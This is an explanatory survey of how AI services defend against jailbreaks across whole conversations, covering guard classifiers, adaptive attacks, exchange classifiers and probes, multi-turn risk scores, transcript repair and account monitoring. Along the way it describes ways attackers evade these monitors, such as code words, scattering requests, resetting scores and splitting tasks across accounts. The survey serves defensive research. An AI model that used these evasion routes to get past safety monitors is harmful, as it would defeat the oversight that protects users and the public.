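| Prompt-Guard | 54.0% | 0.8% |
| Prompt-Guard and perplexity filter | 69.6% | 9.1% |
| Prompt-Guard and WildGuard | 86.7% | 9.6% |
| Prompt-Guard, WildGuard and perplexity filter | 90.2% | 12.1% |
| Five guard models and a safety reminder | 97.4% | 9.2% |

WildGuard and the other guard models are language models trained to recognise harmful requests or answers. They classify a text by its meaning, whereas a perplexity filter measures only how unusual the text is, so the best combination uses little from the defences developed in image research. The perplexity filter caught some attacks that the others missed, but each time it also reduced quality somewhat.

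The best combination adds 2.16 seconds per reply. Luo and Han also tested it on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, where it reduced attack success by 100% and 96%. It rejected about 8% of harmless requests worded to resemble harmful ones, none of which the models had refused on their own.

These results are for single messages. Luo and Han left out the most capable models because attacks almost never worked on them in trial runs. They also chose attacks that worked well on undefended models, so none of the attacks had been designed to beat these combinations.

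### Attacks designed for the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks against 12 published defences, some for jailbreaks and some for prompt injection. The 12 included circuit breakers and two other defences that train the model on attacks. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

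The researchers adapted general search techniques, none of them fundamentally new, to each defence and ran them for much longer than the original tests had. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The participants beat the defence in every scenario, while a fixed set of known attacks failed in all of them. Against one defence that adds an optimised safety text to the prompt, two automated searches succeeded 96% and 98% of the time.

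A low success rate for old attacks is weak evidence of how well a defence will work once attackers know about it. Nasr and colleagues attribute this problem to a lack of effective automated attacks on language models. The existing ones need a lot of compute, so researchers test their defences on fixed lists of old prompts or run general-purpose attacks with little compute.

These results have two limits. The experiments tested each defence alone, so a combination might hold up better. They also gave the attacker a large computing budget, because the aim was to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing that would take.

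### Does it help to raise the attacker's cost?

Jain and colleagues argue that defenders should measure how much computation an attack requires. A text attack such as GCG already takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image, so a defence that multiplies the computation again may be worth having even if attackers can still beat it. They add that secrecy helps in practice, since Apple's Face ID and YouTube's Content ID both depend partly on keeping their models hidden.

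Boreiko and colleagues measured how much two filters increased the computation random search needed to attack Llama 2 7B. For a typical attack, their pair-counting filter raised it by about half, and a filter that used the model's own perplexity raised it about sevenfold. The attack still succeeded 62% of the time against each filter, down from 90% with no filter. They consider the perplexity filter a source of false security, since it slows the attacker down without making the model any harder to fool. Nasr and colleagues similarly argue that needing a day on a cluster of ordinary GPUs is no real barrier.

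Making attacks harder to construct deters attackers more if they have to construct them often. In the earlier example, an attack took 100 units of effort to construct and the attacker had 50 questions. If a filter makes construction take seven times as much effort, an attacker who needs a new attack for every question spends about 35,000 units instead of 5,000. An attacker who can use the same attack for all 50 questions spends 750 units instead of 150, or 15 units per question.

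A filter that takes little compute can still be useful as one layer of a defence. Jain and colleagues suggest sending suspicious prompts to a slower check instead of rejecting them, which would spare most of the ordinary users whose code or unusual spelling set off the filter. A provider could also count how often each account triggers the filter. An automated search might send thousands of strange prompts before one works, so the provider could close the account before the search succeeds.

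These defences don't help against a plain follow-up question after a jailbreak has succeeded. If the customer who tricked the restaurant's chatbot into revealing its soup recipe now asks for the bread recipe, the new message has low perplexity and no suffix to erase. Changing a few characters in that message doesn't change the role play earlier in the transcript. A filter that checks only the newest message can therefore stop the attack only when the jailbreak first arrives.

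## How can a service defend a whole conversation?

A filter that checks only the newest message has no basis for blocking "say more about the second step", since people also write that when following a recipe or filling in a tax form. After a jailbreak, the danger is in the earlier answer that "the second step" refers to and in the reply the model is about to write.

*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares two ways of running the same detector on multi-turn conversations. When the detector scored each user message alone, it raised a false alarm in 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of harmful ones. When it scored each message together with the user's earlier ones, those rates fell to 22% and 4.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 82 harmless and 142 harmful conversations. If so, including the earlier messages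 avoided false alarms in 24 harmless conversations and caught three more harmful ones. A 22% false alarm rate is still far too high for a public service.

Besides checking messages, a service can check the model's replies, keep a running score for the conversation, alter the transcript or the model's activations, or act against the account.

### Checking the reply in its context

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) added two classifiers to a Claude model, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. They began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, it allowed school chemistry and forbade help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training then wrote example requests and answers for each category. Software multiplied the examples by translating them, rewording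 them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks.

After each token the model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful, and the service cuts the reply off once the estimate passes a threshold. This catches some requests that the input classifier misses. For example, "Say more about the second step" gets past the input classifier, but a useful reply has to contain harmful details, which the output classifier can often recognise without seeing the question.

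Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack an early version and offered rewards of up to $15,000. The attackers needed one jailbreak that would make the model answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. One apparent success exploited a fault in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

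The early version refused too many ordinary requests to be practical. An improved one refused over 95% of new jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. It raised the refusal rate in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of this design. Attackers could scatter a request through a longer, harmless text, or have the model answer in code words. For example, if a customer persuaded the restaurant's chatbot to call the soup "paint", a classifier that checks only the reply would find instructions for mixing paint.

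To fix this, they built an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then checks the growing reply together with the conversation before it. That lets it connect "paint" with soup, or "the second step" with the answer it continues. They then reduced the computation needed by using a small classifier for all traffic and a larger one only for suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the first check is done by a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's own activations, with weights trained to indicate harmful content. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, it would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

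| System | Computing cost of the safeguards | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Refusals in ordinary traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then an exchange classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A jailbreak counts as serious here if it gets answers to at least six of eight questions, with half the detail an unguarded model would give. These rates are based on very few cases. The first system had 13 serious jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier had two in 226,000. At the first system's rate, 226,000 attempts would produce about four, and two or fewer would occur by chance about a fifth of the time. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19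 expected at the first system's rate, which is better evidence of an improvement.

Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the last two systems. But experts outside the programme found some universal jailbreaks for the third, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The final system adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model and refuses 0.05% of traffic, which Anthropic describes as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic, so most of that drop did not come from the new architecture.

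The probe had to learn from labels for whole exchanges. Suppose two replies open with the same paragraph and only one goes on to give forbidden instructions. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm, so the probe could rate the opening harmless and change its rating later. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd token wouldn't stop a reply.

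Anthropic argues that an attacker will find it much harder to manipulate a model's activations than its output, but this depends on the attacker's access. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, gave an attacker full access to two open models and to HiddenDetect, an existing detector that uses activations. The attacker both jailbroke the model and escaped detection in 78% of attempts on Llama 2 and 90% on Vicuna. A customer with black-box access would have to search by trial and error while the provider monitors the attempts.

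Disguising requests and answers can also reduce the accuracy of the answers an attacker gets. Two such attacks cut Claude Opus 4's score on difficult science questions from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other, though Zhu and colleagues found that more capable models lose less accuracy.

Neither classifier paper reports how often a follow-up query succeeded after a first attempt had worked. A serious jailbreak must get the model to answer most of the eight questions, but the counts don't show whether the answers came from one conversation or several.

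### Adding up evidence across turns

Each message in a slow attack may look only slightly suspicious. *SafeDream* (2026) adds up these weak signals with a method from industrial quality control called a cumulative sum. If r is the estimated risk of a turn, its log odds are Λ = ln(r/(1 − r)), and the running total is

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

Here κ is the average log odds in harmless conversations, and the system raises an alarm when G reaches a limit A. Suppose harmless turns have a typical risk of 5%, an attacker's turns have a risk of 20%, and A is 5. Each of the attacker's turns adds about 1.56 to G, so G passes 5 on the fourth turn. A rule that flagged only single turns with a risk above 50% would miss this attack.

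According to *SafeDream*, this method detects a change as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms. The mathematical result behind this claim assumes that the scores follow one fixed pattern before the change and another after it, but an attacker doesn't have to keep to a pattern. In the example, an attacker could follow three suspicious messages with five innocent ones, each with a risk of 2%, and bring the total back to zero.

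*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks more specific signs, such as how far the topic has moved, how much the model has disclosed and whether its refusals are weakening. The last two are particularly relevant after a partial success. It also measures how long a detector takes to raise an alarm, which matters if every extra turn gives the attacker another answer.

*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) provides a guarantee about how many attacks it will stop, which none of these running scores has. After each turn, the system computes a score that is low when the conversation looks like a jailbreak. The service stops the conversation the first time the score is at or below a threshold λ, and withholds the reply that triggered the stop.

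To choose λ, the provider collects n malicious conversations and marks the first harmful reply in each. It then picks the lowest threshold that would have stopped at least (n + 1)γ of them in time, where γ is the share of attacks it wants to stop. With 60 conversations and a γ of 95%, that is 61 × 0.95 = 57.95, so the threshold must stop 58 of the 60. The guarantee is

P(a new malicious conversation stops before the user receives a harmful reply) ≥ γ

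Every malicious conversation has a lowest threshold that would stop it in time. If the new conversation comes from the same source as the 60 old ones, its threshold is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 61. A λ that covers the first 58 places therefore stops the new conversation in time with a probability of at least 58/61, or 95.1%.

The guarantee holds for any score and any number of calibration conversations, but it is useless when there are too few. With 15 conversations and a γ of 95%, the threshold would have to stop 15.2 of the 15, which is impossible, so the rule refuses every conversation. A provider needs at least 19 malicious conversations for calibration before the rule can give a 95% guarantee without refusing everything.

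The main assumption is that the conversations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. Turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way. The assumption could hold if the provider hired red-teamers at random from a fixed pool and then faced another member of that pool. Real attackers can violate it because they arrive after the provider has set the threshold and share the methods that get past it. When Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem calibrated the system on some attack strategies and tested it on others, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

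The guarantee is also an average over attacks. A system that stops 95% of malicious conversations may miss one particular method every time, and an attacker who finds that method can keep using it.

The guarantee puts no limit on false refusals, so the quality of the score matters. Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem combined existing jailbreak classifiers with a measure of how much a turn differs from a collection of harmless ones. They then set every system to refuse 5% of harmless conversations and counted the malicious conversations in which a harmful reply still reached the user:

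| Attacker and target | Llama Guard 3, latest turn only | Llama Guard 3, with history | Best single classifier | Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI attacker, GPT-5 | 22.1% | 42.8% | 5.8% | 3.8% |
| AI attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22.6% | 60.6% | 9.6% | 10.1% |
| Human-written attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40.7% | 37.2% | 31.4% | 19.8% |
| Human-written attacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash told to comply | 68.5% | 69.7% | 56.2% | 47.2% |

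Conf-Guard missed far more of the attacks written by people than of those written by a model. A provider could still require it to stop 95% of human-written attacks, but Conf-Guard would then refuse many more harmless conversations.

Giving Llama Guard the conversation history made it much worse against the AI attacker but made little difference against the human-written attacks, possibly because it is a small classifier trained on few long histories. A provider should therefore test the effect of adding context to an existing filter before relying on it. Most of the scores in Conf-Guard depend only on the latest turn, and the conversation matters mainly because the threshold accounts for every chance to raise an alarm.

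Results from different detectors are also hard to compare. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label a conversation as a jailbreak if the user merely attempted one, while others require a harmful reply. A detector that waits for a harmful reply will score badly on the first kind of dataset. Waiting is risky in practice too, since Yang and colleagues found that a plain second question sometimes succeeded after the first attack had failed.

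Conf-Guard counts a conversation as a failure once the user receives one harmful reply. Its tests therefore measure how well it prevents the first harmful reply, but not how soon it would stop the follow-up queries.

### Ending or repairing a conversation

A service can end a conversation to get rid of a jailbroken transcript, but whether this works depends on what the user can still do afterward. In August 2025, Anthropic introduced a feature that lets Claude end some conversations. The user can't send anything more in that thread, but can start a new chat immediately or edit and retry an earlier message. Retrying creates a new branch so that people don't lose a long piece of work, but it could also let an attacker continue from just after the harmful answer. To remove the jailbreak, a service would have to block every branch that contains it.

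A gentler option is to keep the conversation and remove only the harmful part. Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, tested repairs of this kind for false claims instead of jailbreaks. In each test, a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question. Shnaidman then tried to undo the pressure and measured what was left of it:

Δ = P(wrong answer after repair) − P(wrong answer in a clean conversation)

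The tests covered seven open models and two sets of 500 questions, which makes 14 combinations. A repair counted as successful only if the model's accuracy and confidence also returned almost to normal.

| Repair | Combinations restored |
|---|---|
| The user withdraws the claim, a system message says to ignore it, or the model checks its own answer | 2–3 of 14 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 of 14 |
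| A reconstruction of the facts of the task replaces it | 12 of 14 |
| Software deletes all the turns with pressure | 14 of 14 |

After the user asked one Mistral model to ignore the earlier claim, the probability of the wrong answer was still 66 points above normal. Deleting some of the turns helped, but behaviour returned fully to normal only when all of them were deleted. This is unsurprising, since deleting them all leaves the model with almost the same text as a clean conversation.

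If jailbreaks behave similarly, telling a model to disregard an earlier harmful answer will do little, and the service should delete the answer instead. It would also have to delete the attacker's message, because role-play instructions can keep working without the answer they produced. Replacing the harmful answer with a refusal might work better than deleting it, because models comply less often after an earlier refusal. A customer who sends the whole transcript through an API can put the deleted text back, so the provider would need to check the transcript at every request.

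Developers can also train models on long dialogues. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) includes instructions for turning a model's unsafe replies in these dialogues into brief refusals that offer a safe alternative but no partial help. The rewritten dialogues show a model how to refuse late in a conversation. But if every unsafe reply becomes a refusal, the model only practises avoiding a first lapse. To teach it to recover from one, developers would have to leave the first harmful answer in place and rewrite only the later ones.

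The provider can intervene in the model's activations as well, since it runs the model. Lu and colleagues, who measured how far a model drifts from its usual assistant character, also tried to limit the drift. At several layers they applied the rule

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

where h is the activation, v is the direction that points towards the assistant character, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position along that direction and τ is the lowest position they allow. If the position is 3 and the minimum is 5, the rule adds 2. If the position is 7, the rule changes nothing.

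On 1,100 jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The jailbreaks worked 65–89% of the time on unmodified models, so they would still work about 26–36% of the time after a reduction of that size. Lu and colleagues also chose the settings based on results from these tests, so the 60% figure is probably somewhat optimistic.

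One of their example conversations is a rare record of what happens after a jailbreak. They had Qwen 3 32B play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and it answered several unethical requests. The user then asked ordinary questions that called for explanations, and the model moved back towards its assistant character. It refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs. So a jailbreak can wear off without any defence, at least in one conversation with one model. When they replayed the conversation with the limit on drift, the model redirected or refused the harmful requests from the start. The replay didn't test whether the limit can restore a model that has already been jailbroken, which would require switching it on after the first harmful answer.

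Kadali and Papalexakis tried a cruder intervention on single prompts, skipping the layers whose activations looked most like those of a jailbreak. It blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts on a Llama model that had no safety training left, and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

Ending a chat necessarily removes a jailbreak, as long as no branch of the chat keeps it. For transcript repair, training on dialogues and limits on activations, no test has yet started from a successful jailbreak and measured the persistence lift with and without the defence.

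### Monitoring accounts

An attacker can reset a conversation's score by opening a new chat for every question. A provider can prevent this by attaching the score to the account. The cumulative sum then works the same way but carries over from one chat to the next.

The drawback is that heavy users have more chances to trigger a false alarm. If errors are independent and the false alarm rate is 0.05% per exchange, someone who sends 1,000 messages a month has a 39% chance of at least one false flag, but only a 1.4% chance of three or more. A provider should therefore not ban anyone for a single flag, and it can take smaller steps first, such as stricter refusals for that account. A ban often only delays people who can buy another account.

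Monitoring all accounts together helps most against widely shared jailbreaks. Suppose the provider notices 1% of a jailbreak's uses. On average, it will miss 99 uses before it notices one. If thousands of people have the text, that might take an hour. But an attacker who keeps the jailbreak private and uses it to ask 50 questions has a 60% chance of never being noticed.

In rapid response, the provider uses the first few examples of a new jailbreak as training data. It has a language model generate many variations of them, retrains its classifier on the variations and checks that ordinary requests still get through. Sharma and colleagues' method suits this because it already generates new attacks from descriptions of known techniques. Retraining on variations should stop more rewordings than blocking the exact text would. The provider still has to notice the jailbreak first, and an attacker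 can use it freely until the new classifier is running.

Another defence is to give a suspected attacker a decoy that resembles an answer. *HoneyTrap* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this with four cooperating model agents. One delays the attacker with vague replies, one offers plausible but useless suggestions, one studies the logs and one coordinates the others. The researchers tested the system on 100 attack conversations and 100 harmless ones, each three to ten turns long. Attack success was on average 69% lower than with earlier defences. The target models, which included GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are now old.

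Decoys may work best on non-experts, the attackers that providers worry about most. Sharma and colleagues point out that non-experts usually can't verify scientific information, so they need a reliable source. A few false answers would make the source much less useful to them. But an attacker who suspects a decoy can ask the same question from another account and compare the replies.

Giving a harmless user a decoy by mistake is worse than refusing them by mistake, because a user who is refused at least knows to look elsewhere. A nurse asking about overdoses could get a vague or misleading answer and trust it. Decoys left in the transcript might also encourage the main model to comply, because it may treat a reply that appears to comply as an example to follow. The service should therefore keep decoys out of the text that the main model receives.

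There is little public evidence on how well any account-level defence works, partly because only providers have the logs. Zhou and colleagues found that researchers evaluate defences on production services less than half as often as they evaluate attacks there.

### How errors add up over a conversation

A detector that runs at every turn has many chances to be wrong. If it has a 1% false alarm rate and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags a harmless conversation of 50 turns is

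1 − 0.99⁵⁰ = 39.5%

To keep this below 1% over 50 turns, the rate per turn would have to be about 0.02%, or one in 5,000. Anthropic's latest classifiers have a rate of 0.05%, which gives 2.5% over 50 turns.

Repeated checks help the defender when the model is giving harmful answers. If a detector catches each harmful answer with probability p, the average number that pass before the first one it catches is

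(1 − p)/p

With p at 40%, this is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A detector that misses most harmful answers could therefore end a jailbroken session quickly, if one detection closes the session permanently.

This also assumes that the detector's errors are independent, which is unlikely within one conversation. The same jailbreak stays in the transcript and the model may use the same code words in every reply, so whatever fooled the detector once will probably fool it again. Suppose the detector catches each answer 75% of the time for half of all jailbreaks and 5% of the time for the other half, so that the average is still 40%. In a session of 50 questions, an average of about 0.3 answers get through before the first catch for the first half of jailbreaks, and about 17.5 for the second. The overall average is about nine answers, compared with 1.5 if errors were independent.

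Once one answer gets past the detector, the attacker is more likely to have a jailbreak that the detector misses. In this example, the chance of catching the next answer falls from 40% to 20% after one answer has passed, and to 10% after two. The detector is therefore weakest in the conversations where the attacker will want to ask follow-up questions.

Correlation has a different effect on false alarms. If they all fall on the same 1% of conversations, the detector doesn't wrongly interrupt the other 99%. But it may repeatedly interrupt the same people, such as a toxicologist whose ordinary work resembles a forbidden subject. Even a rule that requires three flags offers them little protection.

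Combining two detectors helps only if they make different mistakes. Two independent detectors that each catch 40% of harmful answers would together catch 64%, so on average about 0.6 harmful answers would pass before one was caught. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of their probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than the scores of two separate classifiers. This may explain why adding the probe improved detection more than adding a second classifier did.

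### Objections to tracking conversations

Monitoring conversations raises privacy concerns. Zhou and colleagues list conversation history among the user data that a service must protect, and note that such data often contains personal or regulated information. Within one chat, a detector needs only the text that the model already processes, and if it uses a cumulative sum, it can store a single number between turns. Account monitoring is harder to justify because it links conversations that a user may have kept separate. Keeping only scores would reduce the intrusion, but without the text, a provider can't show a banned customer what they did wrong or check whether the ban was a mistake.

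Tracking can also interrupt legitimate work. At the 5% refusal rate in the Conf-Guard tests, a service would end one harmless conversation in 20, perhaps after hours of work on a document. A provider can reduce the damage by responding in stages, first sending a suspicious exchange to a better classifier, then refusing one reply, and closing the conversation only if the problem continues. Each stage gives an attacker another chance, so it makes sense to be stricter about weapons than about offensive jokes. Extra checks can also slow the service down, and Mia and colleagues point out that the delay may recur at every step of an agent's planning, tool use and verification.

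An attacker can avoid both conversation and account scores by splitting a harmful task across several accounts, so that no single history looks alarming. Providers can look for shared payment details, matching phrases or accounts that are active in turn, but a careful attacker can avoid leaving such links. A check on each reply will still stop any piece that is harmful in itself. If every piece is harmless alone, the attacker has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers, which a novice may be unable to do. A single service has no convincing defence against an attacker with those skills.

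The success of exchange classifiers suggests that strong checks on every reply could make session tracking unnecessary where the forbidden material is narrow and recognisable, as with weapons. A classifier that caught 99% of harmful answers independently would let through an average of only 0.01 harmful answers before the first catch, and a running score could hardly improve on that. The argument is weaker for fraud or hacking, where each reply may be ordinary advice and only the sequence shows the purpose. Even for weapons, correlated errors mean that an attacker who gets past the classifier once may do so repeatedly. A running score then helps only if it uses evidence that the classifier lacks, such as failed attempts before the first success.
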